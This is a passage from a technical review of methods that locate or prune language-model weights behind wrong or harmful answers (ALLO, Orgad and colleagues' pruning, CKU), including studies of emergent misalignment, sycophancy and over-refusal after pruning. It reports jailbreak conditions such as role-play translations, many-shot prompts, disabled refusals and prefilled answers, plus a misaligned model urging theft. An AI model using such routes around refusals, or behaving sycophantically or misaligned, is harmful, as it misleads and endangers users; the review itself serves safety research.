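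$$w' - w = -\alpha \sum_j \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(d_j)}{\partial w}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_j \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(d_j)}{\partial w} = \frac{w - w'}{\alpha}.$$

Chen and colleagues use the sum of gradients as their score, which they get by subtracting one saved model from another, with no further computation. The score is approximate because the model changes as the gradients accumulate. For instance, once the copy ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, similar pairs add little to the sum.

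The ranking uses only the size of each weight's change, not its sign, because a weight that DPO lowers a lot is as relevant as one it raises a lot. The learning rate is the same for all weights, so dividing by it does not change their order.

Adding up gradients can also hide relevant weights. If half of the triples push a weight up and the other half push it down equally hard, its score is zero even though every triple depends on it. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that gradients cancelled out for about 8% of the weights in a model trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 20% that changed consistently.

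Chen and colleagues cite Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) for the idea that gradients measure influence. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* estimates how much a training example changes the loss on a test example. How far a weight moves is a different quantity, but the two are closely related in plain gradient descent. If the gradient is $g$, one step moves the weight by $-\alpha g$ and changes the loss by about $-\alpha g^2$, so the weights that move furthest also lower the loss most.

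This relation weakens with adaptive optimisers, which give each weight its own step size. As *LESS* (2024) points out, developers usually fine-tune language models with one of these, Adam. Its update is

$$\Delta w = -\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}},$$

where $m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.1 at every step and another has a gradient of 0.001. Plain gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. With Adam, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is about 1 for both, so they move equally far and get the same score, although moving the first lowers the loss 100 times as much. A weight whose gradient alternates between 0.1 and $-0.1$ barely moves at all. So after training with Adam, the score mostly reflects how consistently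 the data push a weight in one direction, and says much less about how hard they push.

Rounding can distort the score further. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappear, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). The stored value of a 0.5 weight changes only if the weight moves by about 0.002, while a 0.005 weight needs to move by only about 0.00002. Comparing two models saved in this format can therefore miss real changes to large weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning, finds that rounding makes training appear to change even fewer weights than it does, but does not cause the underlying pattern.

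The score still identifies the weights that DPO moved most, and training them may well work better than training others. But inferring that these weights are important for this data is clearly justified only for plain gradient descent, so for real models the inference needs experimental support.

### Marking the tokens to forget

A negative response usually contains many harmless words, such as "can", "go" and "by car" in the explanation that John is going to a race track. A model that learned to avoid these words would get worse at writing, so ALLO uses a second, smaller model to mark the tokens at fault.

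This token-level reward model comes from RLMEC, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, based it on how a teacher corrects homework. They gave a strong model a question, the correct solution and a wrong answer, and asked it to fix the answer with as few edits as possible. They then trained a small model to make the same kind of corrections. Given a wrong answer, the small model assigns high probabilities to tokens it would keep and low ones to tokens it would replace, so its probabilities can serve as scores for each token.

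RLMEC trains the small model to find the first wrong step as well as to rewrite the solution. RUCAIBox's *ALLO*, the code repository for the newer method, keeps only the rewriting task. In ALLO, the strong model that provides the example corrections is GPT-4. With $P_{\text{re}}$ for the small model's probability, the mark for the $j$-th token of a negative response is

$$r_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_{\text{re}}(y^-_j) < u,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

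and the forgetting stage uses only tokens with $r_j = 1$.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold $u$ to 0.95, so ALLO marks a token for forgetting even if the small model assigns it a 0.9 probability of being right. RLMEC, by contrast, punishes tokens in a wrong answer only if their probability is below 0.5. Many of the tokens that ALLO marks could therefore be in places where another wording would have been just as good.

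The marks should still help when a response labelled negative is actually correct. A correct answer needs few edits, so most of its tokens should have high probabilities and not be forgotten.

### Forgetting and learning

The forgetting stage uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning loss from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*. It is essentially DPO without the positive response, so it only lowers the probability of the negative one relative to the reference model. ALLO applies it token by token:

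$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = -\sum_j \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta\, r_j \log \frac{P(y^-_j)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-_j)}\right),$$

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. An unmarked token has $r_j = 0$, so its term is always $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$. A constant has no gradient, and the token has no direct effect on training.

This stage changes only the top-scoring 5% of weights for question answering and mathematics, and the top 10% for instruction following. In a model with seven billion weights, 5% is about 350 million, so "locating" here is far less precise than in work on knowledge neurons, where a fact might be linked to four neurons.

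The learning stage then trains more weights from the same ranking with DPO. It updates the top 10% for question answering, 15% for instruction following and 20% for mathematics. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{learn}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_j \log \frac{P(y^+_j)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+_j)} - \beta \sum_j q_j \log \frac{P(y^-_j)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-_j)}\right).$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss except for $q_j$, which removes some tokens from the negative response. At each step, ALLO computes $P(y^-_j)/P_{\text{ref}}(y^-_j)$ for each token in that response and sets $q_j$ to zero for the 20% with the highest ratios, or 50% for mathematics. These tokens have become more probable during training even though the loss lowers the probability of the negative response as a whole. Chen and colleagues regard them as noise that disrupts training. Some probably also appear in the positive response,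 in which case lowering their probability would work against what the model is learning.

The forgetting stage is much weaker than the learning stage. Its learning rate is $10^{-7}$ for question answering and instruction following, and $5 \times 10^{-8}$ for mathematics. The learning stage's rate is 50 times higher in the first two areas and 20 times higher in mathematics. The 15,732 training examples for question answering make up about 490 batches of 32. If the optimiser was Adam, one pass at the forgetting rate could move a weight by only about 0.00005. The learning stage also updates every weight that the forgetting stage updates, so it can easily outweigh the earlier change.

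### Results on ten datasets

Chen and colleagues tested ALLO on LLaMA 2 7B, a model that Meta released in 2023. They used ten test datasets, of which four cover question answering, four cover mathematics and two cover instruction following. For each area, they first fine-tuned the model on example answers, then trained this starting model further with ALLO or one of the other methods. They measured accuracy on question answering and mathematics. For instruction following, GPT-3.5 Turbo compared each answer with one from the starting model, so the starting model's win rate is 50% by definition.

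| Method | Question answering | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.45 | 51.1 | 50.00 |
| NPO | 59.00 | 51.3 | 50.58 |
| DPO | 62.99 | 52.0 | 61.05 |
| R-DPO | 63.83 | 52.2 | 63.10 |
| IPO | 44.06 | 52.2 | 63.68 |
| SimPO | 53.89 | 52.4 | 62.11 |
| ALLO | 64.67 | 52.6 | 65.34 |

R-DPO, IPO and SimPO are other ways to train on preference data. ALLO has the best average in all three areas, but it leads the next method by less than two points in each. In question answering, it got 59 more of the 4,307 test questions right than DPO did. The largest gain was on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult instructions, where the win rate rose from 68.3% to 74.9%. Some of the competing methods may have had poor settings, although Chen and colleagues report adjusting them for each task. IPO left the model 14 points worse at question answering than before training.

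ALLO also used more resources than DPO. It needs a full DPO run to choose which weights to train, and it marks tokens using corrections from GPT-4. Its lead over DPO could come from these corrections, from ignoring noisy tokens or from training fewer weights, as well as from choosing the right weights.

NPO alone trains the model on negative responses and shows it nothing new, yet accuracy in question answering rose from 58.45% to 59.00%. Chen and colleagues argue that the model must therefore have held both aligned and unaligned knowledge, and that forgetting the unaligned knowledge brought out the aligned knowledge. The gain amounts to 27 questions out of 4,307, and it has a simpler explanation. Suppose the model gives the race track a probability of 0.5, the train station 0.4 and the other options 0.1 in total. If training lowers the race track to 0.3 and leaves the scores of the other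 options alone, softmax raises the train station to 0.56. The model now answers correctly without having lost anything it knew about race tracks. The result does suggest that the model often already gave the correct answer a fairly high probability, but it doesn't show that NPO removed knowledge.

### Removing one part at a time

Chen and colleagues tested what each part of ALLO contributes by changing or removing one part at a time on six of the datasets. Some versions train the lowest-scoring weights instead of the highest-scoring ones, and these provide the paper's best evidence on whether location matters. The table compares the main results with those for the starting model and DPO.

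| Version | QASC | OpenBookQA | MATH | MAWPS | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.51 | 52.60 | 11.8 | 79.9 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| DPO | 60.37 | 57.00 | 12.2 | 81.7 | 53.80 | 68.30 |
| Full ALLO | 62.31 | 59.60 | 13.0 | 82.5 | 55.78 | 74.90 |
| Forgetting in the lowest-scoring weights | 62.20 | 59.40 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 55.29 | 70.80 |
| Forgetting in all weights | 61.77 | 58.80 | 13.1 | 82.4 | 55.22 | 73.20 |
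| Forgetting without token marks | 61.56 | 58.20 | 12.7 | 82.3 | 55.47 | 73.20 |
| No forgetting stage | 62.20 | 59.20 | 12.3 | 82.2 | 55.60 | 72.60 |
| Learning in the lowest-scoring weights | 61.77 | 59.00 | 10.2 | 70.9 | 51.74 | 61.20 |
| Learning in all weights | 61.66 | 58.20 | 12.7 | 81.7 | 53.98 | 69.70 |
| Forgetting stage only | 56.16 | 53.20 | 11.8 | 79.9 | 51.37 | 50.20 |

For the two question-answering datasets, it made almost no difference which weights the forgetting was applied to. The gap between 62.31% and 62.20% on QASC is one question out of 926, and the gap on OpenBookQA is one out of 500. If the high-scoring weights held the unaligned knowledge behind wrong answers, forgetting in the weights least connected to the data should have been clearly worse. Leaving out the forgetting stage lowered the score by only one question on QASC and two on OpenBookQA. Forgetting without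 the token marks was worse than not forgetting at all, by six questions on QASC and five on OpenBookQA.

Arena-Hard gives the claim more support. Forgetting in the high-scoring weights brought the win rate to 74.9%, compared with 72.6% without forgetting and 70.8% with forgetting in the lowest-scoring weights. One would expect this order if location mattered. With only 500 prompts, however, the choice of prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of about two points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the other test of instruction following, which has 805 prompts, the three versions are within half a point of one another. The 4.1-point gap on Arena-Hard is therefore suggestive, but the experiment needs to be repeated with several random seeds.

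Forgetting seems to have helped on MATH, where accuracy was 13.0% with it and 12.3% without. Location probably contributed little, since forgetting in all weights reached 13.1%. The forgetting stage alone did not change accuracy on MATH or MAWPS, and the win rate on Arena-Hard after it was 50.2%. If this stage removed unaligned knowledge, the effect appeared only after the learning stage.

The choice of weights mattered much more in the learning stage. When that stage trained the lowest-scoring weights, accuracy on MAWPS fell to 70.9%, nine points below the starting model, and the win rate on Arena-Hard was 13.7 points below that of full ALLO. On the question-answering datasets, however, training these weights worked slightly better than training all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that many weights are redundant. It also suggests that, for question answering, training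 only a few weights matters more than which ones are trained.

The lowest-scoring weights are a weak baseline because they are an extreme choice. DPO barely moved them, perhaps because the data gave no consistent direction in which to move them. Forcing the model to learn through them could do damage that training randomly chosen weights would not. ALLO was not compared with training the same number of random weights, a baseline that *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) recommends for studying how many weights fine-tuning needs. *SliceFine* (2025) reports that training a random 1% of the weights in each matrix at a time, with a new selection made periodically, gives competitive accuracy on commonsense and mathematical reasoning for LLaMA 2 7B and other models. Without a random baseline, it is unclear how much of ALLO's advantage comes from the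 scores.

### The comparison behind the claim

Chen and colleagues wrote the sentence about negative responses to explain the results of another experiment, in which they varied how they trained the reference model. They used DPO on pairs of responses, ordinary fine-tuning on positive responses, or NPO on negative responses. Each method gave a different ranking of the weights, and they ran the rest of ALLO with each ranking. The DPO ranking led to the best performance on every task they tested, which they attributed to DPO's use of both positive and negative responses.

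The experiment therefore shows that choosing weights with negative responses alone worked worse than choosing them with pairs. It does not isolate what the negative responses contribute to the pairs. Because it measures success by performance after all the training, it is evidence about which weights are best to update, not about where the knowledge is stored or which weights are causally necessary. Ranking weights with DPO may also have an advantage simply because the learning stage uses DPO too.

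ALLO's design gives another reason to doubt that it specifically finds unaligned knowledge. The forgetting and learning stages select weights from the same ranking, so every weight used for forgetting is also used for learning. Finding a separate store of bad knowledge would require a score that distinguishes it from good knowledge, which the DPO score cannot do because it mixes the effects of the positive and negative responses.

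Later studies of DPO support the idea that its changes are concentrated in a minority of weights. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published versions of two Tulu 3 models from before and after DPO, and found that 81% of the weights in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one were effectively unchanged. In a separate run, they restarted training and updated only the weights that full DPO had changed. The average score on five tests was 41.9, slightly above the 40.3 from training all weights, which fits with the preliminary experiment behind ALLO. The set of changed weights is also partly reproducible. With two random seeds, each run changed about 37% of the weights, and about 60% of those changed in both runs.

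But these weights hardly form a location. Mukherjee and colleagues found them in similar proportions in nearly every layer and matrix. About 40% of them also depended on the random seed, which should not affect where knowledge is stored in the original model. The overlap between runs may be smaller for other kinds of training. In models trained by reinforcement learning on answers a program can check, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that different runs take different shortcuts through the space of weights.

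A weight can also change a lot without having stored harmful knowledge. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* found that only 31.8% of DPO's reduction in toxic output came from switching off the neurons that promote toxic text, which had been the standard explanation. DPO also added signals that steer the output away from toxicity, so some of the weights it changed had gained a new function. A score based on how much each weight changed does not distinguish these weights from ones that had produced the toxic text.

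The John question is the only case that Chen and colleagues present in detail. The model answered it incorrectly after DPO but correctly after ALLO, when it gave the tickets as a reason. But the model's explanation after DPO had already linked ordering tickets to travel, so the correction doesn't necessarily mean that the race track association was gone. One could test this by rephrasing the question, or by training the model briefly on other texts about racing and asking again.

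## Scoring individual weights with harmful responses

ALLO's score does not distinguish weights that produced bad answers from weights that have learned to prevent them. A more direct approach is to estimate, for each weight, how much less likely a given negative response would become if that weight were zero. Researchers can then prune the weights chosen this way, meaning set them to zero, and check whether the model still gives such responses.

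In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used harmful responses to score individual weights. They pruned at most about one weight in 100,000, and three models then produced much less harmful content under most of the conditions they tested. This is stronger evidence than ALLO's that negative responses can locate something in a model, but the responses seem to have located the ability to write harmful text, not the knowledge behind it.

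### Weight times gradient

Let $\mathcal{L}(w)$ be the loss on a negative response as a function of one weight. The earlier estimate of what removing a weight does to the loss is the first term of a Taylor expansion:

$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(w) \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} + \frac{w^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial w^2}.$$

Orgad and colleagues define their importance score as $w$ times the gradient, without the minus sign. If a weight's score is negative, pruning it should raise the loss and make the response less likely, so the weight supports the response. A weight with a positive score suppresses the response.

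To stop a response, one needs the sign of each weight's score, because a ranking by size alone mixes the weights that produce the response with those that suppress it. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* ranks by size alone, but for another purpose.

The table shows how the choice works for four weights. The benign score is the size of the same product, averaged over ordinary responses that the model should keep giving.

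| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful response | Harm score | Benign score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 1.0 | Keep, because ordinary tasks need it |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.05 | Prune |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.05 | Prune |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.03 | Keep, because it suppresses the response |

Pruning weights 2 and 3 should raise the loss by 0.8, which reduces the probability of the harmful response to $e^{-0.8}$, or about 45%, of its original value. If the method ignored signs, weight 4 would also look like a good candidate, since it barely matters for ordinary tasks. But pruning all three would raise the loss by only 0.5, and the response would keep about 61% of its probability instead of 45%.

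Ignoring the sign makes sense for the benign score. Suppose a weight has a score of $-0.4$ on half of the ordinary responses and $+0.4$ on the other half. The signed average is zero, which would leave the weight unprotected even though pruning it would disturb all of those responses. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.4, so the weight is kept. Orgad and colleagues compared the options and found that this combination gave the best trade-off between safety and general ability.

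The score identifies weights that are causally needed, at least when each is considered on its own. In the toy model of John's destination, the answer is "race track" when $a \times b + c$ is above zero, with $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = -1$. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of this sum with respect to that weight gives 2, 2 and $-1$, which matches the effect of removing each weight individually. The score therefore correctly picks out $a$ and $b$, but it cannot show that training stored the association in $a$ alone, and it would never select $c$, the best weight to update.

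The scores are less reliable for groups of weights. Adding the scores of $a$ and $b$ predicts that removing both would lower the total by 4, but it falls by only 2 because the two only work as a pair. Leaving out the second-order term of the expansion can also cause errors. If the loss is $0.1(w-2)^2$ and the weight is at 2, the gradient and the score are both zero, but pruning the weight raises the loss by 0.4. Orgad and colleagues therefore use the scores only to choose weights, and measure the effects after pruning them.

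### Pruning the weights behind harmful responses

The three models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B, all trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The harm scores required harmful responses in each model's own words, so Orgad and colleagues disabled the model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. They kept another 100 requests for choosing settings. For the benign scores, they used 412 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, after filtering out anything related to safety.

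They then took the weights with the strongest harm scores and subtracted those with the highest benign scores:

$$S = S_{\text{harm}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{benign}}(p),$$

where $q$ and $p$ set the lengths of the two lists. The list of protected weights was 10 to 17 times as long as the list of candidates. What remained was about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters. In an 8B model, 0.0005% is around 40,000 weights, whereas ALLO's forgetting stage trains about 350 million weights in a slightly smaller model.

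Chat models normally receive text with special markers that show who is speaking. Scoring worked much better on text without these markers, which supports the earlier warning that gradients also pick up weights for output format. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the markers had drawn the score towards weights that process the layout of a conversation.

To measure harmfulness, they used StrongREJECT, an automatic score from 0 to 1 that depends on how willingly the model complies and how specific the information in its response is. They tested the models under conditions known to get around refusals. The table gives the average score before and after pruning for three of these conditions.

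| Test condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Further training on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| Long prompts with 256 harmful examples | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

Pruning helped in every case, but unevenly. With 16 harmful examples in the prompt instead of 256, the pruned Llama model scored slightly higher than the original, at 0.245 compared with 0.218. Training on harmless data also undid part of the effect in the largest model, Qwen2.5 32B. Before that training, the pruned model had scored only 0.013 on plain English requests.

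In the hardest condition, the researchers disabled refusals and supplied the opening words of the answer. On AdvBench requests, the best settings that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 0.10 reduced harmfulness by 92% to 97%. On requests from HEx-PHI, a separate test set, the Llama model's harmfulness score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the two pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The weights chosen with one set of harmful responses therefore mattered for others too, but two of the three models kept much of their ability to produce such responses.

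Pruning reduced ordinary abilities only slightly on standard tests. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in the Llama model and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen model. These tests did not measure unnecessary refusals, which rose sharply in the Llama model. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a topic close to some requests that models learn to refuse. The original Llama model refused 2.3% of them, and the pruned one refused 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered about 90% of the questions at length, but often apologised first.

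### Transfer across harm types

Orgad and colleagues tested whether harmful responses on different topics come from separate sets of weights, in which case each topic would need its own search. They scored weights using one kind of harmful response, such as malware, pruned the model based on those scores, and then tested it on another kind, such as hate speech. They removed requests that belonged to both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data when comparing malware with privacy. Pruning with any one category substantially reduced harmful responses in all the others.

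The weights selected for different harm categories also overlapped more with each other than with those selected for trivia questions, where the overlap was close to zero. So the transfer is unlikely to come from general damage to the model. Orgad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of harm depend on a shared mechanism.

The finance result suggests that the shared weights may have the narrower role of helping models answer the kinds of requests they have learned to refuse, whether or not the answers would be harmful. Refusals rose after pruning, but harmfulness also fell when the researchers had disabled refusals, so a stronger tendency to refuse cannot fully explain the drop.

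### Random weights, next-ranked weights and facts

To test whether pruning any similar set of weights would have the same effect, Orgad and colleagues replaced each weight in their pruning set with a random one of similar size from the same matrix. They pruned three of these random sets, and each left harmfulness and general ability practically unchanged. This rules out the number and size of the weights as the explanation, but the control is weak because very few individual weights in a large model matter for anything.

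As a harder test of the ranking, Orgad and colleagues kept the top-scoring weights and pruned the same number ranked just below them. This also reduced harmfulness, but by less than pruning the top-scoring weights, and the gap was wider under stronger attacks and in the Qwen models. The order of the ranking is therefore informative. But some weights below the cut-off also contribute to harmful responses, so 0.0005% is the share of weights that was enough to disrupt the behaviour, and the share that takes part in it is larger.

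The weights are also not confined to one part of the network. When Orgad and colleagues pruned only the chosen weights within a limited range of layers, they needed a range of 16 of the 32 layers in the Llama model to match the effect of pruning them all. In the Qwen models, even half of the layers was not enough. Refusal was much more concentrated, in five to seven adjacent layers. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) instead traced harmful responses to late MLP layers and a few neurons in the last layer, by intervening on layers and neurons and measuring how the output changed. Those neurons act as a gate between answering and refusing. The findings may differ partly because a gate controls whether the model answers, while Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights that produce the answer. Even so, the layers they found for refusal were nearer the middle of the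 model than the end.

In the most important control for the wider claim, Orgad and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions in place of harmful responses. This time they could not find a separable set of weights. As factual accuracy fell, the ability to produce harmful text fell roughly in proportion in all three models. They suggest that factual recall relies on general language mechanisms that many other abilities also use.

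So the method does not isolate every ability, which makes its success with harm more meaningful. Mistakes may be harder to remove this way. A wrong answer about John's destination draws on ordinary knowledge and reading, and the trivia result suggests that such knowledge is hard to prune without wider damage. But the experiment tested factual recall as a whole, so a single fact or a particular kind of mistake could still have its own small set of weights.

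### Producing harm and knowing about it

Harmful responses might depend on the pruned weights because those weights hold dangerous information, or because they turn information held elsewhere into an answer. Orgad and colleagues tried to distinguish these two possibilities by asking the pruned models whether a request was harmful and why.

After pruning, the Llama model refused every request for an explanation, up from half before, and the smaller Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 1% to 99%. When the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer, the models showed that they had kept most of their ability to explain. On a scale from 1 to 5, the quality of explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for the Llama model and from 5.0 to 3.9 for the Qwen model. The ability to detect harmful requests was less well preserved than Orgad and colleagues' summary suggests. The pruned Llama model called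 32% of harmless requests harmful, compared with 2% before.

A model can explain why a request is dangerous without knowing how to carry it out, so this test alone cannot show that the instructions survived. Further training gives better evidence. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, much of the harmful output came back. Thirty examples are far too few to teach the details of every topic in the test set, so most of what the models then wrote must already have been in the weights. They write that "pruning removes the generative mechanism but does not erase the model's underlying knowledge."

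The recovery was incomplete. Orgad and colleagues noticed that StrongREJECT gave high scores to responses that had the form of harmful instructions but little usable content, so they asked another model to rate from 1 to 10 how useful each response would be to a malicious user. The median rating was 9 for fine-tuned models without pruning, while pruned and fine-tuned models received many more low ratings. As with relearning tests in general, it is unclear whether some knowledge was lost or 30 examples were too few to restore access to it.

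Orgad and colleagues found causally needed weights, which is one of the three meanings of "locate", but they did not find where the knowledge is stored. They also say that they do not intend pruning as a ready-to-use safety measure. Disrupting harmful output may still be useful to a developer whose model runs on a company's servers. The surviving knowledge is a much bigger problem if others can download and train the model.

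### When the weights become separable

Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment training produces the compact set of weights. Their best evidence comes from OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published copies from successive stages of training. With refusals disabled, the researchers looked for the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning could achieve at each stage without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 0.10. This reduction was 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. It rose to 94.1% after the next stage, DPO, and to 95.6% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

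Before DPO, pruning mostly made the model refuse more, so most of the benefit disappeared when refusals were disabled. After DPO, pruning disrupted the harmful answers themselves. DPO trains on negative responses, so if it caused this change, training on them helps gather the harmful behaviour into fewer weights, where a later search can find it. Negative responses would then help concentrate the behaviour as well as locate it. Orgad and colleagues caution that the stages differ in several ways, and that only a controlled training experiment could show whether DPO was responsible.

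Other models mostly fit the pattern. When the researchers supplied the opening words but did not disable refusals, and allowed trivia accuracy to fall by at most 0.05, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in the aligned Llama model and by 47.5% in the version before alignment training. But in the Qwen models, harmfulness was separable even before instruction training, and pruning reduced it by about 93%. Orgad and colleagues point out that these early Qwen versions already refuse some requests, and suggest that the pretraining data included examples of refusal. If so, a distinct stage of alignment training may not be necessary for harmfulness to become separable.

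Model size also seems to matter. In the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5, they could not separate harmful responses from general ability. In the 7B version they could, but with a significant trade-off, and the 14B and 32B versions gave the best results. Much of the unlearning literature uses 7B models, so its findings may understate how separable harmful behaviour is in larger ones.

### Emergent misalignment

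Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly elsewhere. For instance, a model trained to give poor medical advice might recommend a crime to someone who asks about their marriage. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, appearing much more on some questions than on others.

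If the same weights produce many kinds of harmful response, training that strengthens them for one kind should strengthen them for the rest, which would explain emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested this with three datasets of bad advice, about medicine, extreme sports and financial risk. They used 1,000 examples from a dataset to score and prune weights, then fine-tuned the pruned model on 5,000 others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the answers to eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and fell outside the topic of the training data.

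Pruning beforehand substantially reduced the rate of such answers, while pruning random weights did not. The reduction was usually about as large when the examples for pruning and fine-tuning came from different datasets. In one example, a user was fed up with their husband. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the unpruned Qwen2.5 14B suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the pruned model suggested couples therapy.

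Pruning made the bad advice spread less, but it didn't stop the model from learning it. When Orgad and colleagues tested the models on the examples they had used to choose the weights, pruned and unpruned models gave bad advice on the training topic to almost the same degree. The pruned model could therefore still learn the narrow behaviour through its other weights.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) blocked a small set of directions in a model's activations throughout fine-tuning, and the misaligned answers disappeared. The score for the narrow behaviour also fell, from 0.902 to zero. When training was instead kept from changing certain weight matrices along the same directions, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The two interventions applied to different parts of the model, so they are not a clean comparison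 of activations and weights. They do show that directions can carry emergent misalignment in the activations without being a useful target in the weights.

When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights they had found with harmful requests from AdvBench, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less than when they pruned weights found with bad advice. Answering a harmful request and volunteering bad advice therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, which limits how far a single mechanism can explain harm. Someone looking for unaligned knowledge would have to collect negative responses of both kinds.

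The other concern is how stable emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small properties of the training data strongly affect it. In one experiment, a few good examples seemed to cure it almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in response length. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned and unpruned models on the same data, so a quirk of the data cannot by itself explain the difference between them. It could still affect the size of that difference or how well it carries over to other datasets.

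### Sycophancy: a wrong answer with useful weights

Most of this evidence concerns harm, but in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used the same method on factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes a wrong one. Their score has the opposite sign, so they prune the weights with the highest values.

To score the weights, the researchers collected 512 cases in which a model had given in to pressure. They protected weights that mattered for neutral questions and general instructions, then pruned only 1,000 weights each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both models gave in less often, including on new questions and under kinds of pressure absent from the scoring data. Their performance on general tests stayed close to the original.

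The choice of weights was also fairly reproducible. When Shapira and colleagues repeated it with different examples and random seeds, 70% to 85% of the selected weights were the same. That is higher than the figure of about 60% in Mukherjee and colleagues' DPO runs, although the two figures measure different things.

But the pruned models also became less likely to accept corrections from experts, reference works and search tools, even when their first answer had been wrong. To find out why, Shapira and colleagues scored the weights again, using only cases in which a model had changed its answer because of a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as those for sycophancy. The models seem to use some of the same weights to respond to any new claim, and to become sycophantic when a user's unsupported opinion influences their answers too much.

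So negative responses can reliably identify weights that produce a mistake, but the model may still need those weights. The method protects only behaviour included in the protected data, which contained no corrections from reliable sources. Adding them might preserve some of the useful behaviour, but the overlap suggests that it would also protect some of the weights that produce sycophancy.

### Freezing useful weights instead

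Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU), the method in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, scores weights with useful responses from Alpaca instead of harmful ones. It then freezes the highest-scoring weights and trains the rest to make harmful responses less likely. CKU works only on MLP layers. Its score is unsigned, which is enough for choosing the weights that matter for useful answers, regardless of the direction of their effect.

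The four weights in the earlier example show how this differs from pruning. With weight 1 frozen, CKU can train the other three, moving each along its gradient to raise the loss on the harmful response. After a step of size 0.5, weight 2 goes from $-1.0$ to $-0.8$ and weight 3 from 0.5 to 0.1, so both move towards zero. Weight 4, which suppresses the harmful response, goes from 1.5 to 1.6 and suppresses it more strongly, whereas pruning could at best have left it unchanged.

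In tests, Llama 2 7B was safest when CKU froze 80% of the weights in each MLP layer it trained. Its general ability was best when CKU trained only a group of four layers, roughly layers 8 to 12. These settings still leave on the order of 100 million trainable weights, thousands of times as many as Orgad and colleagues pruned.

The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of adversarial harmful requests that the model answers. A response counted as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so incoherent text would also count. The rate fell from 27.10% to 12.71% with automatically generated adversarial prompts on a test set called AdvExtent, and from 10.79% to 0.48% with a fixed role-play prompt. The model was much less robust when the tests varied how it sampled its words and left out its usual system instructions, answering 71% of harmful requests, down from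 92%.

General ability barely changed. Average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and common sense fell from 57.54% to 57.51%, and for Llama 3 8B from 61.24% to 61.18%. CKU generally did at least as well as the five other safety methods compared, though one of them, which fine-tunes a model to resist attack prompts, had lower attack success than CKU under another of the conditions.

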